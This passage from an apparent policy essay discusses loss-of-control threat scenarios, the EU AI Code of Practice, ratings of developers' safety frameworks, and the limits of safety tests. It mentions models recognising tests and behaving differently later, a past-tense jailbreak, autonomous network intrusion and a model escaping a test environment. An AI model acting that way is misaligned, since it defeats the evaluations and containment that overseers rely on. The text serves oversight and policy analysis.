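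*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests a way to link such restrictions to test results. An organisation gives a model multiple-choice questions about the job it will do, looks at the wrong answers, and works out what access and permissions the model would need to act on them. It then removes those that the right answers don't require.

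In one example, an intelligence analyst with secret clearance asks an AI assistant to summarise notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification mark. The assistant should leave those lines out of the summary and refer them to a human reviewer. Possible errors include marking the lines without telling anyone and passing them on. The safeguard is therefore to prevent the assistant from editing the notes or summarising unmarked lines. The assistant can still do its job under these restrictions, and nobody has to estimate how likely an error is.

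Pistillo and colleagues illustrate their method but do not test a model. They acknowledge that the method inherits the weaknesses of benchmarks, including that models can recognise tests. If a model gave the right answer during the test and did something else later, the organisation would have no wrong answers to work from. The method can also find only the mistakes that someone thought to include among the options.

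### Developers' scenarios and the European duty

AI developers that have signed the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, have committed to developing appropriate scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. The code requires an appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail but sets no minimum. Developers must then base their risk modelling on the scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may express the estimates in words.

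Signing the code is voluntary, and is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. As Stix and colleagues point out, the code doesn't imply that a loss of control must be irreversible, so signatories should also write scenarios in which people regain control after some damage. How much effect the duty has will depend on what regulators accept as "appropriate", since a company could write one short scenario for each risk and claim that it had complied.

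Published safety frameworks give some idea of what companies do when nobody specifies the details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. On risk modelling, which covers threat scenarios, Meta scored highest, at 41 per cent, followed by xAI at 31 per cent.

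Meta's framework lists the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent and describes threat scenarios that could produce them. In one, an AI system breaks into a fully updated corporate network and completes the whole attack without human help, much more cheaply than criminals could buy the same service. Meta also names a capability that would make this possible, which testers can look for. xAI's framework sets out the critical steps in a biological or chemical attack. Most of the other frameworks name a danger and a threshold without explaining how reaching the threshold would lead to the danger.

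No developer publishes a probability or severity score for its scenarios, and none scored above 10 per cent on using the results of adversarial testing to update them. Judging by their published frameworks, companies therefore carry out parts of the first three stages and largely omit the fourth. The frameworks are also weakest on the scenarios that are hardest to test, with a median score of 6 per cent for measures against loss of control.

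Stelling and colleagues rated documents, not practice, so low scores don't prove that the companies are careless. A company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. The version of Anthropic's policy they assessed was replaced in February 2026. They also work for SaferAI, which helped one of the developers, G42, write its framework. Malcolm Murray co-wrote both the ratings and the quantified cyberattack models. Unsurprisingly, the organisation's criteria reward companies for quantifying risk. A good score doesn't always come with a binding promise. Meta, which did best on risk modelling, declined to sign the European code in 2025.

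### Could speculation justify any policy?

A sceptic can object that an untestable scenario is speculation, and that a clever writer can produce one to support any policy. The escaped-model scenario might justify monitoring every customer who rents a server, but an opponent could write an equally vivid scenario in which a hostile government takes over the monitoring system. Neither event has happened or can be staged as a test.

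Cohere gives a more restrained version of this objection in its framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company leaves out the risk that AI systems act autonomously or copy themselves, because studies of such capabilities use immature methods and often don't explain clearly how harm would follow. Bengio and colleagues also list the shortage of detailed threat modelling as a gap in the evidence, but they treat that gap as a reason to do more threat modelling.

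Splitting a scenario into steps makes it harder to use as an excuse for measures such as monitoring. Supporters of monitoring have to say which step it would block, and critics can ask whether the evidence shows that the step is feasible and whether something cheaper would also block it. If the concern is that models might pass identity checks, better checks would address it without monitoring what customers run. Anyone proposing an expensive measure to block a step whose feasibility rests only on judgement should also have to explain why a test or drill couldn't come first.

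This only partly answers the objection. Some steps will still rest on judgement, and a government may have to act on them because it can't wait for the evidence. Apollo Research holds that nobody could credibly verify that a world was completely safe from loss of control. If so, no test result could show that precautions were unnecessary, and people could use the same scenario to justify them indefinitely. The obvious safeguard is to give burdensome measures an expiry date. Their supporters would then have to argue for them again using the evidence available by then, and repeated failed attempts to carry out a step should count against the measures that depend on it.

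### Taking a pass for safety

The opposite mistake is to treat a passed test as proof that the danger is absent. The biology trial found no significant difference between novices with and without AI, but that doesn't show that AI gives novices no help in making viruses. With AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent without it, and the 95 per cent range for the effect ran from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

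Even a precise result applies only to the conditions of the test. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as supporting conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores remained similar to those of the more reliable versions. Other researchers got past safeguards by putting a harmful request into the past tense, a weakness that a developer who tested only the present tense would have missed.

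A test can also fail to contain the model, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. As models become more capable, the test environment needs its own threat scenario, with defined steps and people on call.

Tests are still worth running. Without the biology trial, policymakers would still be relying on forecasts that overestimated both groups. A pass is useful evidence if the record states what passed, when, and with how much help. A later team could check and build on a hypothetical entry such as "No escape in 200 attempts by this model in March, with filters on and no human accomplice." Analysts should stop relying on the result when the developer releases a new model or gives the old one wider access, because either change could make possible a step that the test seemed to rule out.
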